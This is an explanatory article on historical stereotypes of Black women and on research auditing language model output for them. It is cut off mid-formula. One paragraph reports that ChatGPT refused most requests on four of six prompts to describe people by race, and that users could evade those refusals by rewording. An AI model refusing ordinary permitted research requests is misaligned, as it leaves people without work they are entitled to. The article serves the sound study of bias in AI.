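# Stereotypes of Black women in language model output, and how to audit for them

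## The archetypes and where they come from

American books, films and advertisements have long portrayed Black women through a handful of stock figures. The Mammy is a contented servant who dotes on her employers' children. The Jezebel is sexually insatiable, the Sapphire is loud and hostile, and the Strong Black Woman endures any hardship without asking for help. Historians trace the older figures to slavery, and Black feminist scholars have explained whose interests each one served. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous quantities of text, and these figures appear in a good deal of it. Researchers have therefore begun to check what the models write about Black women. Anyone doing this needs to recognize the figures, including the ones that sound like compliments.

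### Four terms

A stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are like, such as the belief that Black women are angry. An archetype is a recurring character who stands for the group, with a particular appearance, temperament and usually a storyline. One example is a large Black woman in an apron who scolds her employer and would die for his children.

"Controlling image" is the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's term for a stereotype that helps justify oppression. In *Black Feminist Thought*, Collins argues that powerful groups keep certain figures in circulation because the figures make racism, sexism and poverty seem natural. If Black women are seen as born servants, nobody has to explain why they hold the worst-paid domestic jobs. On this view, the figure's accuracy hardly matters, because its purpose is to disguise how one group treats another. A researcher can count how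 often Mammies appear in a thousand machine-written stories, but the count alone won't show whether they have the effect Collins describes.

Moya Bailey coined "misogynoir" in 2008 while writing about misogyny in rap music as a graduate student at Emory University. The word combines "misogyny" with the French word for "black" and describes the mixture of anti-Black racism and contempt for women that Black women face, especially in visual and digital culture. Misogynoir overlaps with the archetypes, but someone can abuse a Black woman online without invoking a stock character, and an admiring story about a tireless Black grandmother can contain an archetype without any visible hostility.

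Scholars disagree about which figures to list. The historian Deborah Gray White's *Ar'n't I a Woman?* (1985), an account of enslaved women's lives, centers on two, the Jezebel and the Mammy. According to Amanda Bresie's review of the book, White thinks Black women remain stuck in those roles. The psychologist Carolyn West, writing for psychotherapists in 1995, used those two and the Sapphire. Collins's list is longer and rather different, and includes a matriarch, a welfare mother and a "Black lady".

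Collins contrasts all her figures with a nineteenth-century ideal of white womanhood that flattered propertied white women. A "true" woman was pious, pure, submissive and domestic. The Jezebel is not pure, and the Sapphire is not submissive. The Mammy comes closest to the ideal because she is devout, obedient and devoted to the home, but the home she cares for is someone else's.

### The Mammy

*The Mammy Caricature*, by the sociologist David Pilgrim for the Jim Crow Museum, describes the Mammy as a dark-skinned, heavy woman, middle-aged or old, with a wide grin and a hearty laugh. She adores the white family she works for, neglects her own, and has no sexual life. These traits can be read as replies to abolitionists. Defenders of slavery could point to her good cheer when abolitionists said that slavery was cruel. White readers of the time would not believe that any white man wanted her,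 so defenders could also use her looks to deny that slaveholders sexually exploited enslaved women.

Very few such women seem to have existed. The historian Catherine Clinton, whom Pilgrim quotes, went through planters' documents from the fifty years after the American Revolution and found only a handful of enslaved women who served as a mistress's right hand. Patricia Turner, a scholar of African American studies, adds that only very rich households could spare women from the fields. The women who worked indoors were usually young, thin and of mixed race, and fewer than one Black woman in ten lived past fifty. White traces the legend mainly to memoirs that white Southerners wrote after the Civil War, but concedes that it had enough basis in fact to be believable.

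The mammy stereotype is based on real work by enslaved women, which slaveholders described as love. The women washed, dressed and fed white children and got up for them at night, as the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Hidden Voices* recounts. Some also nursed white infants while their own went short of milk.

The figure had a new use after Emancipation. Under Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation from about 1877 to the mid-1960s, employers kept most Black women out of shops, offices and telephone exchanges, and the idea that they were born to serve made this look reasonable. It also kept household help cheap. Jo Ann Gibson Robinson, who helped start the Montgomery bus boycott, recalled that in the 1950s a worker earning fifty dollars a week could hire a Black woman to cook, clean, iron and mind the baby for as little as twenty.

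Advertisers also used the Mammy. In 1889 a Missouri newspaper editor, Charles Rutt, named a self-rising pancake flour after Aunt Jemima, a character from a song he had heard minstrels perform. The company that bought the recipe hired Nancy Green, who was born into slavery in Kentucky in 1834, to play Aunt Jemima. At the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, Green cooked pancakes and told visitors stories of an Old South where everybody had been happy. The brand's owners kept the name until 2021.

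In 1923 the US Senate approved a monument in Washington to the Southern Mammy, but the bill died in a House committee after thousands of Black women wrote in protest. The critic Barbara Christian found that the mammy in the narratives of formerly enslaved people was very different from the stereotype. She was cunning, discontented and capable of poisoning her master.

Collins thinks the Mammy matters well beyond domestic service, because white Americans judged every other Black woman against her. She cites Rhetaugh Dumas's 1980 work on Black women executives, whose colleagues expected them to be warm and nurturing and penalised them when they were not. In this extended sense, a Mammy may be a manager or a nurse whose whole role in the story is to look after other people.

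### The Jezebel

The Jezebel stereotype is named after a queen in the Hebrew Bible. She came from Sidon and threatened to kill the prophet Elijah, and her husband, King Ahab of Israel, followed her in worshipping Baal. According to Bible Odyssey's *Jezebel from an African American Perspective*, her name had acquired a sexualised image that white Americans were using against Black women by the eighteenth century at the latest.

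The belief that Black women are lustful is older than the American plantations. European travellers to West Africa saw light clothing, polygamy and unfamiliar dances, and took these as signs of lust. The Jim Crow Museum's *The Jezebel Stereotype* gives examples, including William Bosman's claim that the women of the Guinea coast were "fiery" and hotter than the men.

Slaveholders then used this belief to excuse rape. They claimed that Black women had boundless sexual appetites and desired white men in particular. By this reasoning, a white man had no need to use force, and an enslaved woman was responsible for whatever happened between them. The law also excused rape, because it treated enslaved women as property and did not recognize that they could be raped. People who had lived under slavery contradicted the slaveholders' account. Frederick Douglass wrote that an enslaved woman was at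 the mercy of her master's male relatives, and one woman explained that there was no point in refusing a man who was strong enough to force her.

Slaveholders also created the conditions they cited as evidence that enslaved women were promiscuous. They stripped women for inspection at auctions and gave them too few clothes to cover themselves, then read bare skin as immodesty. They rewarded childbearing, then treated frequent pregnancy as proof of sexual appetite. Some gave a woman a new pig for every child, and others gave her Saturdays off once she had borne six. White describes how people came to discuss particular women's fertility, and with it their sexual lives, in periodicals and at dinner tables.

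The Jezebel stereotype survived emancipation. Over the next century, Southern juries very rarely convicted white men of raping Black women. Manufacturers put naked or half-dressed Black women on ashtrays, fishing lures and cocktail sticks, and mid-century souvenir postcards also sexualised small Black girls. In the early 1970s the Jezebel became a staple of blaxploitation films, low-budget action films made for Black city audiences. In *Coffy* (1973), Pam Grier plays a nurse who poses as a prostitute to kill drug dealers. Collins sees the "hoochie" of 1990s rap as a later version of the stereotype.

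The sociologist K. Sue Jewell described the Jezebel as a light-skinned woman with straight hair and European features. The museum calls this too narrow, since Americans have portrayed Black women of every shade as hypersexual. Someone who searches a text for Jewell's physical description would miss most of the portrayals the museum includes. White Southerners also believed in the hypersexual Jezebel and the asexual Mammy at the same time, so a test that averaged sexual content over many stories about Black women could find nothing unusual even if both figures were present.

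### The Sapphire, the matriarch and the welfare queen

Two white actors, Freeman Gosden and Charles Correll, launched the radio comedy *Amos 'n' Andy* in 1928, imitating Black speech. One of its characters, Sapphire Stevens, regularly berated her husband, Kingfish, a schemer who avoided work, and her name became the label for a stereotype. The Jim Crow Museum's *The Sapphire Caricature* describes a rude, stubborn, overbearing woman with one hand on her hip, who humiliates Black men and constantly complains. Most people now call this stereotype the Angry Black Woman.

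The Sapphire had a milder predecessor in the maids Hattie McDaniel played in films of the 1930s. They talked back to their white employers at a time when Black people who argued with white people risked a beating or worse. The scolding was safe because the maid's loyalty was never in doubt, and it let white audiences think that segregation could not be so harsh. Without that loyalty, the same scolding becomes a threat. The museum describes the Sapphire as a means of social control, a label that people attach to Black women who refuse to be quiet and servile.

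The target of Sapphire's anger has widened over time. Sapphire Stevens was angry with one man, who gave her reason to be. Later television comedies kept the pattern of a woman mocking a feckless man, as Aunt Esther does in *Sanford and Son* (1972–77). During the 2008 presidential campaign, after Michelle Obama said at a rally that she was proud of her country for the first time in her adult life, commentators applied the figure to her, portraying her as angry with the nation. The museum cites a blogger's point that observers think a Black woman who speaks up is looking for a fight, but call a white woman who does the same independent. If that is right, the stereotype can appear in how a narrator judges an action, even when the action itself is ordinary.

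*Recognizing One's Oppression* (Public Seminar, 2016) points out that Collins's list doesn't include the angry Black woman. The closest figure is the matriarch, a mother who is too strong, drives men away and raises her children badly. Other scholars treat the matriarch and the Sapphire as one figure. Collins ties the matriarch closely to a 1965 government report by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then a Department of Labor official, which put much of the blame for Black poverty on the structure of Black families. Earlier Black scholars such as W. E. B. Du Bois had also noticed households headed by women but saw them as a result of poverty and racism. Collins objects that the matriarchy thesis treated this result as a cause.

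The welfare queen is a related stereotype of a domineering, unmarried Black mother who lives well on other people's taxes. Collins traces it to the "breeder" stereotype of slavery, when slaveholders valued Black women's fertility because each child was their property. When Black families won access to public benefits after the Second World War, the same fertility looked like a cost. During the Reagan years, the welfare queen stereotype helped make cuts to social spending seem just.

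Collins's "Black lady", the educated professional who works twice as hard as everyone around her, is easier to mistake for praise. Collins argues that she is partly a Mammy, devoted to her job instead of a white family, and partly a matriarch, too assertive to marry.

### The Strong Black Woman

The Strong Black Woman is the most flattering of the figures, and scholars dispute its origin more than any other's. Psychologists who study the ideal break it into emotional restraint, independence and caretaking. Olivia Pope, the political fixer in the television series *Scandal*, is a familiar example.

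On one account, outsiders created the stereotype of the strong Black woman. Slaveholders had an interest in believing that Black women could bear labour and pain that would break a white lady, and the Mammy stereotype already depicted a Black woman who worked around the clock without complaint. In *Black Macho and the Myth of the Superwoman* (1979), Michele Wallace attacked the idea of Black women's superhuman strength as a myth rooted in slavery. People who believe that Black women can cope with anything feel free to ask more of them and see no need to lighten their load.

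In *Sister Citizen* (2011), the political scientist Melissa Harris-Perry gives Black women a larger part in creating the figure of the Strong Black Woman. She argues that many of them respond to the Jezebel, the Mammy and the Sapphire by putting on "a mantle of strength". She compares their situation to a psychology experiment in which people sat in a tilted chair in a tilted room and tried to straighten up. Some lined themselves up with the room and believed they were vertical. Black women, she says, are trying to stand straight in a room full of crooked images, and strength is one way they have found to do it. This defence is also harmful, since a woman who convinces everybody that she needs no help may convince herself as well. The journalist Joan Morgan announced in 1999 that she was retiring from the role because it was killing her, and later studies have linked the ideal to psychological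 distress.

The two accounts can both be true, but Harris-Perry's probably explains more because it allows for the many Black women who speak of their strength with pride. This also makes language models harder to test, because the same word, "strong", can be a woman's claim about her own life or a template that a model applies to nearly every Black woman, whatever the user asked for.

### Why race and gender do not simply add up

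All of these stereotypes are specific to Black women. People don't apply the Mammy to Black men or to white women, so anyone who looks for racism and sexism separately can miss them. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this problem intersectionality in 1989, starting from cases that included *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which a federal court in Missouri decided in 1976.

Five Black women sued General Motors over its policy of laying off its newest workers first. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs during a recession. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, all of them white, for years before 1964. It suggested that the plaintiffs pursue their race claim by joining a separate suit against the company. It refused to let them combine the two claims, saying this would give them a "super-remedy"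 that Congress had never intended.

Crenshaw objected that comparing women with men and Black workers with white workers can miss discrimination against Black women. A company can pass the first test if it treats white women well and the second if it treats Black men well, even if one of its policies harms only Black women. An audit that only scores a language model separately for gender bias and racial bias can miss bias against Black women for the same reason.

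In 2013, the psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau published a survey on whether people hold separate stereotypes of Black women. They asked 627 American undergraduates to list ten attributes from the cultural stereotype of a group. Each student was assigned one of seventeen groups: five ethnic groups, men, women, and the ten combinations of ethnicity and gender, such as Black women or Latino men. The students answered in their own words, so the researchers did not limit in advance what a stereotype could contain.

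The lists for combinations of ethnicity and gender included attributes that were on neither the ethnic group's list nor the gender's. The stereotype of an ethnic group generally resembled that of its men more than that of its women, so "Black people", with no gender given, tended to bring to mind Black men. The stereotype of "women" was closest to that of white women and furthest from that of Black women. With seventeen groups, fewer than forty students on average described each one. They reported what they thought the culture believed, not necessarily what they believed themselves, but this is arguably the right thing to ask about when tracing figures through a culture's writing. The result fits the archetypes well, since adding the usual stereotype of women as gentle and yielding to almost any stereotype of Black people does not produce the Sapphire. Statisticians call such a departure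 from the sum an interaction.

### How a language model learns

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. They first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word or piece of a word in text from websites, books and other sources. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more likely. The model can learn the Mammy stereotype this way without being told what it is. If words like "resilient" follow mentions of Black women more often than mentions of white women in the training text, the model will tend to pick up that pattern along with the grammar. In the second stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers, and then people compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. The developers usually fit a separate model to these judgements to predict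 how a rater would score any answer, and adjust the main model towards answers that score well. Many now have another AI system supply some of the ratings. Human raters will readily mark down a slur or a leering description, but they have much less reason to mark down a warm paragraph about a Black grandmother who never gave up. The second stage could therefore remove most of the insults from a model's writing and leave the compliments.

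## The Strong Black Woman in generated self-descriptions

A model that avoids insults can still describe nearly every Black woman in the same admiring way. The first detailed evidence comes from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), which prompted two OpenAI models to describe imaginary people of different races and genders, then identified the words that distinguished each group's descriptions. *Marked Personas* tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) in December 2022 and GPT-4 in May 2023, so the results are for models that are now several generations old.

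In one GPT-4 description, a Black woman looks in a mirror. Her eyes sparkle with "an unspoken strength and resilience", and the description calls her hair a crown passed down by generations of strong Black women. In another, a White man at a mirror notes that his pale skin reddens if he forgets sunscreen. The researchers picked these examples, so the contrast proves little by itself. To show a pattern, they needed many descriptions and a fair way to compare them.

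### Marked and unmarked groups

The study's approach is based on markedness, an idea from linguistics. English adds an "s" to most plural nouns and nothing to singular ones, so the plural is marked and the singular is the unmarked default. In 1982 the linguist Linda Waugh applied the idea to social groups. American writers usually mention a person's race only if the person is not White, and they tend to treat men as the default. White people and men are therefore unmarked in American English, while Black women are marked by both race and gender.

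A description can stereotype a group without any hostile words if it repeatedly emphasizes how the group differs from the default. "Petite" and "curvy", for instance, only have meaning relative to a body the writer considers normal. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for words that distinguish a marked group's descriptions from those of White people and of men. They justify these defaults with earlier work showing that web text presents whiteness and masculinity as standard, and that models trained on it learn the same assumption.

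### The prompts

The researchers paired each of five racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with each of three genders (man, woman and nonbinary), making 15 combinations. They took the groups from Ghavami and Peplau's survey of American undergraduates and added nonbinary people.

The researchers used six prompts to request a description of a person from one of these combinations, which they call a persona. The plainest was "Describe a Black woman", with the race and gender varied. Others told the model to imagine being the person, or to write in the first person. The longest, taken from a 2022 experiment with human writers, asked for a paragraph that would convince readers its author was, say, a Black woman, without stating this outright. Such a prompt encourages stereotypes, because the writer has to include something that strangers will recognise. But the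 researchers found no significant difference in the top-ranked words between prompts, so they analysed all the answers together.

They collected 15 answers to each of the six prompts, or 90 personas for each combination from each model. With 15 combinations and two models, this came to 2,700 personas. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 1 so that the answers would vary more.

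### Comparing the words

Simple frequency ratios are a poor guide to which words distinguish two sets of texts because, as the textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* explains, they exaggerate differences in very rare words. If a word occurs three times in one set and never in the other, the ratio is infinite, even though three occurrences could easily be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues dealt with this problem by using a method that the political scientist Burt Monroe and two co-authors published in 2008.

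Call the descriptions of Black women A and the comparison descriptions B. For each word *w*, the method compares the odds of finding *w* in A with the odds of finding it in B:

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{f_w^A+\alpha_w}{n^A+\alpha_0-(f_w^A+\alpha_w)} - \log\frac{f_w^B+\alpha_w}{n^B+\alpha_0-(f_w^B+\alpha_w)}$$

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in a set and *n* is the total number of words in that set. The two α terms are the Dirichlet prior, which works like extra text added to both sets. α₀ is the number of words in this extra text, and α_w is the number of times the word occurs in it. The extra text pulls the two odds closer together, most strongly for words with few real occurrences. The researchers took their prior from the other texts in the dataset.

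The second step divides the result by an estimate of its standard error, which is larger for rarer words:

$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{f_w^A+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{f_w^B+\alpha_w}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "resilience" occurs 60 times in 10,000 words about Black women and 10 times in 10,000 words about White people. The prior has 1,000 words, 5 of which are "resilience". Adding the prior to each set of counts gives odds of 65 to 10,935 for Black women and 15 to 10,985 for White people. The first odds are about 4.35 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 4.35 is 1.47. The standard error is the square root of 1/65 + 1/15, or about 0.286. Dividing 1.47 by 0.286 gives a z-score of about 5.1.

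The rare word from the earlier example has a much lower z-score, only about 1.2 if it occurs three times in A, never in B, and has a prior count of 1.

The researchers kept words with a z-score above 1.96. A word truly equally common in both sets would pass by chance about one time in forty. For a combination such as Black women, a word had to pass twice, once against all the White personas and once against all the men's personas. If men's personas in the invented example used "resilience" 45 times in 10,000 words, the second z-score would be about 1.4 and the word would drop out. The second test removes many words that the models also use for men, but a word can still pass it because of race alone, since four-fifths of the men are not Black.

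An analyst using this method doesn't have to guess in advance which words will matter. In the textbook chapter's example of 900,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, one-star reviews predictably use "worst" and "rude" more than five-star reviews do. They also use more past-tense verbs and more of the pronouns "we" and "us", which few people would think to look for.

The z-scores are probably too high, however. The calculation treats every occurrence of a word as separate evidence, even though one persona may repeat "strength" four times and 15 answers to one prompt are likely to share phrases. An analyst who tests thousands of words will also find some that pass by chance, although the double test reduces the number. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which applies the same comparison to AI feedback on student essays, also requires a word to occur at least 30 times.

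In one of their other checks on the lists, Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise each group's personas after deleting pronouns and every explicit mention of race or gender. On personas held back from training, the classifiers were right 96 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 92 per cent for GPT-3.5. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because only one persona in fifteen is a Black woman's, so a classifier that always answered "no" for that group would be right about 93 per cent of the time. The considerable overlap between the words the classifiers relied on and the words from the z-scores is more reassuring.

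### What the models wrote about Black women

In GPT-4's personas, the words that distinguished Black women included "strength", "resilience", "grace", "beauty", "beautiful", "natural" and "crown". Many others described hair, including "braids", "curls", "coily", "twists" and "coils". "Gravity" was also on the list, presumably because the personas often described hair as defying gravity. Apart from "her", "she" and "woman", GPT-3.5's list contained only "beautiful", "resilient" and "strength".

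Both models' lists included words for beauty, strength and resilience, but only GPT-4's included words for hair. The lists match the Strong Black Woman stereotype closely but only in part, because they include words for endurance but none that clearly refers to emotional restraint, independence or care for others. The word "independent" did distinguish women from men in GPT-3.5's output, but the researchers found it especially in personas of Middle Eastern women.

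The full texts show the endurance more clearly. One GPT-3.5 persona of a Black woman says she comes from "a long line of warrior women". She has faced many struggles, keeps fighting for herself and her community, and speaks out against racism. A White man generated by the same model walks his dog, plays the guitar and reads in his favourite chair. An older model, text-davinci-002, produced a White man who has an office job, a wife and two children, and likes tennis. Its Black woman is strong, confident, talented, powerful and purposeful, and she declares that she is everything a Black woman should be. The texts describe the men's hobbies and habits, but they focus on the women's virtues and give little idea of how either woman spends her free time.

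The researchers also counted the personas that contained "resilient" or "resilience". This count is useful because a word can have a high z-score and still be uncommon. Their chart combines the groups in which fewer than a tenth of personas contained either word. Both words occurred mainly in personas of Black women and other women of colour. In one of the published GPT-3.5 examples, an Asian woman says that her strength is her resilience and that she has had to work hard to get where she is.

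When the researchers tested ChatGPT in May 2023, it refused more often. It always answered two of the six prompts, but for the other four, between 67 and 100 per cent of its responses contained the phrase "language model", usually as part of a refusal to describe anyone by race. When it did answer, the results were similar. Its distinguishing words for Black women included "strength", "grace" and "beauty", and its words for Black people in general included "resilience", "despite", "challenges", "racism", "prove", "twice" and "half". The last two may come from the saying that Black people must work twice as hard to get half as far. The refusals therefore did little to change the portrayals, and a user could avoid being refused by rewording the request.

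### Where the praise may come from

Cheng and colleagues suspect that some of these words are a by-product of attempts to reduce bias. In GPT-3.5's output, "leader" and "powerful" were distinguishing words only for Black people, and "independent" only for women. Older stereotypes denied that these groups had such qualities, so a developer trying to counter the stereotypes might well encourage a model to attribute those qualities to them.

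This description is a problem because the model applies it to only one group. The researchers explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in conversation are expected to say what is relevant. If a manager introduces four new colleagues by name and adds that the fifth is "very capable", listeners will wonder why the fifth needed the remark. Similarly, when a model calls women independent but doesn't say so of men, it suggests that independence is unusual in a woman.

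Alternatively, the models may have learned the pattern from their training text, where stereotypes of ethnic groups have become less negative over time. OpenAI had not disclosed its methods for reducing bias. Its published guide for people who rated an earlier family of models asked them to flag text that "denigrates a protected class", which was the guide's closest reference to stereotyping. Raters may therefore not have flagged complimentary stereotypes. But the guide was written for different models from those in the study, so the researchers could not say which explanation was right.

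### Human writers, and a word list that failed

The 2022 experiment with human writers, by Gauri Kambhatla and two colleagues, allowed a direct comparison. They recruited Black and White Americans, with an average age of 30, through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant wrote a self-description, and then another as an imagined person of a given race. The descriptions of imagined Black people contained the most stereotypes.

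Cheng and colleagues compared these texts with the models' output using the attributes that Ghavami and Peplau's students had listed for Black people and for White people. They calculated the percentage of words in each description that appeared on each list. By this measure, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced more stereotypes than human writers given the same prompt.

GPT-3.5's White personas, however, contained more words from the Black list than its Black personas did. The list included "tall" and "athletic", which GPT-3.5 also applied freely to White men. One persona began with the claim that a white man is generally "tall and athletic with fair skin and light hair". The list also contained eleven words that neither model used, including "criminal", "lazy", "violent" and "uneducated", so a model's score depended on a few complimentary words, several of which fit almost anyone.

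The list worked better on the human writers, who used a wider range of its words. It failed on the models because they expressed stereotypes of Black people in words that the students in the survey had not supplied. The list was also a poor choice for studying Black women, since "tall" and "athletic" sound more like a stereotype of Black men. A researcher who had used only this list would have concluded that GPT-3.5 applied stereotypes of Black people to White people, and would have missed the portrayal of Black women as resilient.

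This failure also weakens the study's claim that the models stereotype more than people do. The claim relies on the same list, which counts every "tall" as a stereotype, while avoiding "lazy" only keeps that word out of a model's total. GPT-4 did at least use more Black-list words in Black personas and more White-list words in White ones, as expected. But it would be safer to say that the models used certain flattering stereotypes more often than people did, and the insulting ones less often.

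### Hardship in the stories

People rarely ask a chatbot simply to describe a Black woman, but they do ask for stories. So the researchers used two short prompts to generate 30 stories for each of the 15 combinations, and compared the words in the same way. In stories about marked groups, especially women of colour, the heroes were often determined, had dreams and worked hard.

In the published example about a Black woman, Delilah Washington is an executive assistant at a media company. She works her way up while her colleagues belittle her, and finally wins a promotion that usually goes to white men. Li Hua, an Asian engineer, also has to prove herself constantly. The story about a white man, Jack, mentions his lifelong hard work in one sentence, to explain how he saved enough money to travel the world. His story is about the travel, while Delilah's is about her work and the prejudice she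 faces there.

The statistical evidence from the Black women's stories is much weaker than this example suggests. Only "her", "she", "black" and the name "Sheila" passed the double test. "Determined" and "worked" were significant for Latine characters, and "career", "independent" and "dreams" for women as a whole, but none of these words was significant for Black women. Thirty stories may be too few to detect any but the most frequent words. A story can also convey hardship through a rude colleague, an unpaid bill or a missed promotion, and counting single words will not show that these share a theme. The evidence that GPT models portrayed Black women's lives as struggles therefore comes largely from reading the stories, and is weaker than the evidence from the personas.

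### What the design leaves out

Every prompt in the study named a race and a gender. This makes the groups easy to compare, but it also suggests that the user is interested in race and gender, so a model might reasonably write about them. The study can't show how the same models would have described a Black woman whose race was implied only by her name or circumstances. Naming race also affects the White personas. White people's race is supposed to go unmentioned, but the prompts named it, and GPT-4 responded by writing about freckles, sunburn and privileges.

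The researchers also had to choose the default groups before they began. White people and men are sensible choices for American English, but comparing Black women with White women or with Black men would have produced different word lists. In Nigeria, Black people are not a marked group. The study covered only English, interpreted the words through American stereotypes, and tested only OpenAI's models. The researchers present it as a way to find patterns and don't claim to have catalogued every stereotype the models produce.

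### Later models

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They applied the same word comparison to five models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's Gemma-3-27B. They covered the same 15 combinations of race and gender, and asked each model for self-descriptions and short social media biographies.

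The ten most frequent distinguishing words for Black women again included "strength", "resilience" and "resilient", along with "sister", "daughter", "justice", "unapologetically" and "ancestors". Those for White women included "blonde", "yoga", "slender" and "approachable". Since different developers built these models, the pattern can't be specific to OpenAI's training. But "strength" and "resilience" were also among the top ten words for Black men, and "resilience" was among those for Black nonbinary people, so Lutz and colleagues describe imposed resilience as a stereotype of Black people in general.

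They also varied how the prompt conveyed the person's identity. Some prompts gave an explicit label, such as "a Hispanic woman". Others gave only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez", or listed the person's categories as on a completed survey form. They combined each of these with three ways of setting up the role: telling the model that it was the person, asking it to think of such a person, or presenting an interview in which the person had already answered questions about race and gender.

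Using a name or an interview in the prompt reduced the share of Black personas that contained words like "strength" and "resilience". Both also made the number of distinguishing words more similar across groups. For Llama-3.3-70B, the standard deviation of that number across groups was about 14 when the prompt gave an explicit label and told the model directly to be the person. Using a name lowered it by about 6, and using an interview by about 5.

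The apparent improvement with names may partly reflect models failing to identify the person as Black, since surnames are an unreliable clue to race. Given the surname Jeanbaptiste, which the researchers had chosen as typical of Black Americans, one model described a history enthusiast from Paris. The interview result is harder to explain this way, because some interviews stated the person's race and still produced fewer stereotypes. This suggests that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' study came from how they prompted the models. An audit that used only bare demographic labels would overestimate how often the theme appears in ordinary use, while one that used only surnames could easily underestimate it.

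Larger models did no better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B produced the most distinguishing words, and the smaller OLMo 2 model, with seven billion parameters, produced the fewest. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models grow. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the study did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini, so we can't conclude from it whether the leading chatbots of late 2026 still write this way.

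*Decoding the Black Box* (2025) offers less direct evidence. It counted the words that ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek used about the writer Maya Angelou. "Resilience" was ChatGPT's second most frequent word, with 61 occurrences against 84 for "Black", and it was among DeepSeek's top seven, with 29. It was not in Claude's top seven, where "experience" and "human" came first. But the study did not compare these counts with counts for writers of other races, and "resilience" is a fair word for Angelou, who wrote "Still I Rise". The counts mostly show that models differ in how often they use the word.

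*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) is closer to everyday use because it studied accounts from real people. The researchers had Llama and Qwen models summarise transcripts of people telling their life stories, then compared the themes of each summary with those of the original. The summaries tended to present Black women at work and White women at leisure. The researchers think the emphasis on work reflects the more strenuous parts of the women's lives. This measure differs from the word lists, and hard work is only one part of the Strong Black Woman stereotype. But each summary can be checked against the woman's own account of how much of her life was work, which isn't possible with an invented persona.

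## Service, struggle and sameness in stories and invented characters

The Strong Black Woman works hard for her own family and community, while the Mammy works hard for a white household in which she ranks low. So a hard-working Black woman in a story isn't necessarily a Mammy. To tell the two apart, a researcher would look at the character's job, her standing among the other characters, and who benefits from her care. Several large studies cover jobs and standing, but most analyze them by race alone. None set out to find the Mammy, so they offer only indirect evidence about her.

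### Who gets the service jobs

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined whom language models put in which jobs. It used GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to invent more than a million American workers. Each prompt named one of 41 occupations but no race or gender, and each answer included a name, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. The study then compared the mix of people in each occupation with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2023.

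Averaged over the occupations and models, the share of Black workers was 9 percentage points too low. The White share was 31 points too low, while the Hispanic share was 17 points too high and the Asian share 12 points too high. White people are the majority in most occupations, so they remain visible even after a 31-point drop. Black workers start from a much smaller share, so losing 9 points removes them almost entirely from many jobs. In GPT-4's output, they appeared mainly in a few stereotyped roles, such as security guard and bus driver.

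Part of the explanation may be that models tend to repeat the most likely answer. If 15 of every 100 workers in an occupation are Black, a model that describes the most typical worker a hundred times will leave out all 15, although no single profile looks wrong. Three of the four models behaved somewhat like this. More variety isn't enough to correct the shortfall, however. Gemini's mix of races was about as varied as the real workforce's, yet in an occupation with a typical share of Black workers, it underrepresented them by about 11 percentage points, the same as the other models.

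The housekeeper result is the most relevant to the Mammy stereotype. All four models overrepresented Hispanic people among housekeepers, by roughly 48 percentage points. Gemini made 96 per cent of its cooks and 99.9 per cent of its housekeepers Hispanic, so almost none of the housekeepers can have been Black women. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) describes a comparable pattern in stories about personal care and service work, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B overrepresented Asian and Pacific Islander characters.

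These results are evidence against the literal Mammy, the domestic servant. But the prompts were about present-day workers, and a request for a story about a 1930s kitchen in Georgia might well produce her. A job title also wouldn't reveal Collins's extended Mammy, the manager or nurse whose whole role is to look after everyone else. The biographies might show this, but van der Linden and colleagues left those for later work. They also couldn't compare the results for Black women with the real workforce, because the government tables they used don't break occupations down by race and gender together.

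### Who helps and who needs help

A character's standing is harder to measure than employment. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) measured it in 500,000 short texts collected between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, who had named a race and a gender in every prompt, Shieh and colleagues named neither. They asked for a story about, for example, an American student who excels in science, and looked at who appeared in the stories.

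The prompts covered 50 situations at school, at work and in personal relationships, each in two versions. In the neutral version, for example, a student does well in science or a doctor works an overtime shift. In the other, one character has more power than another, as when a star student mentors a struggling classmate or the doctor treats a patient. Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times.

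To identify the characters, the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT 3.5 to pick out names and words that indicate gender, such as "she", "Mr" or "husband". About 98 per cent of what it picked out from a hand-labelled sample was correct. They inferred race from first names, mainly using Florida voter records, which give the self-reported race of 27 million people. They divided each character among racial groups in proportion to the races of people with that name. About 86 per cent of people called Amari are Black, so a character called Amari counts as 0.86 of a Black character, with the other 0.14 going to other groups.

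This is fairer than treating every Sarah as White, but it ignores everything else in the story. A character named Sarah who is described as Black would still count mostly as White. The method therefore finds Black women only to the extent that their names are distinctive.

The researchers measured omission in the neutral stories by dividing a group's share of the characters by its share of the US population:

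$$R_{\text{rep}}=\frac{p(\text{group})}{p^{*}(\text{group})}$$

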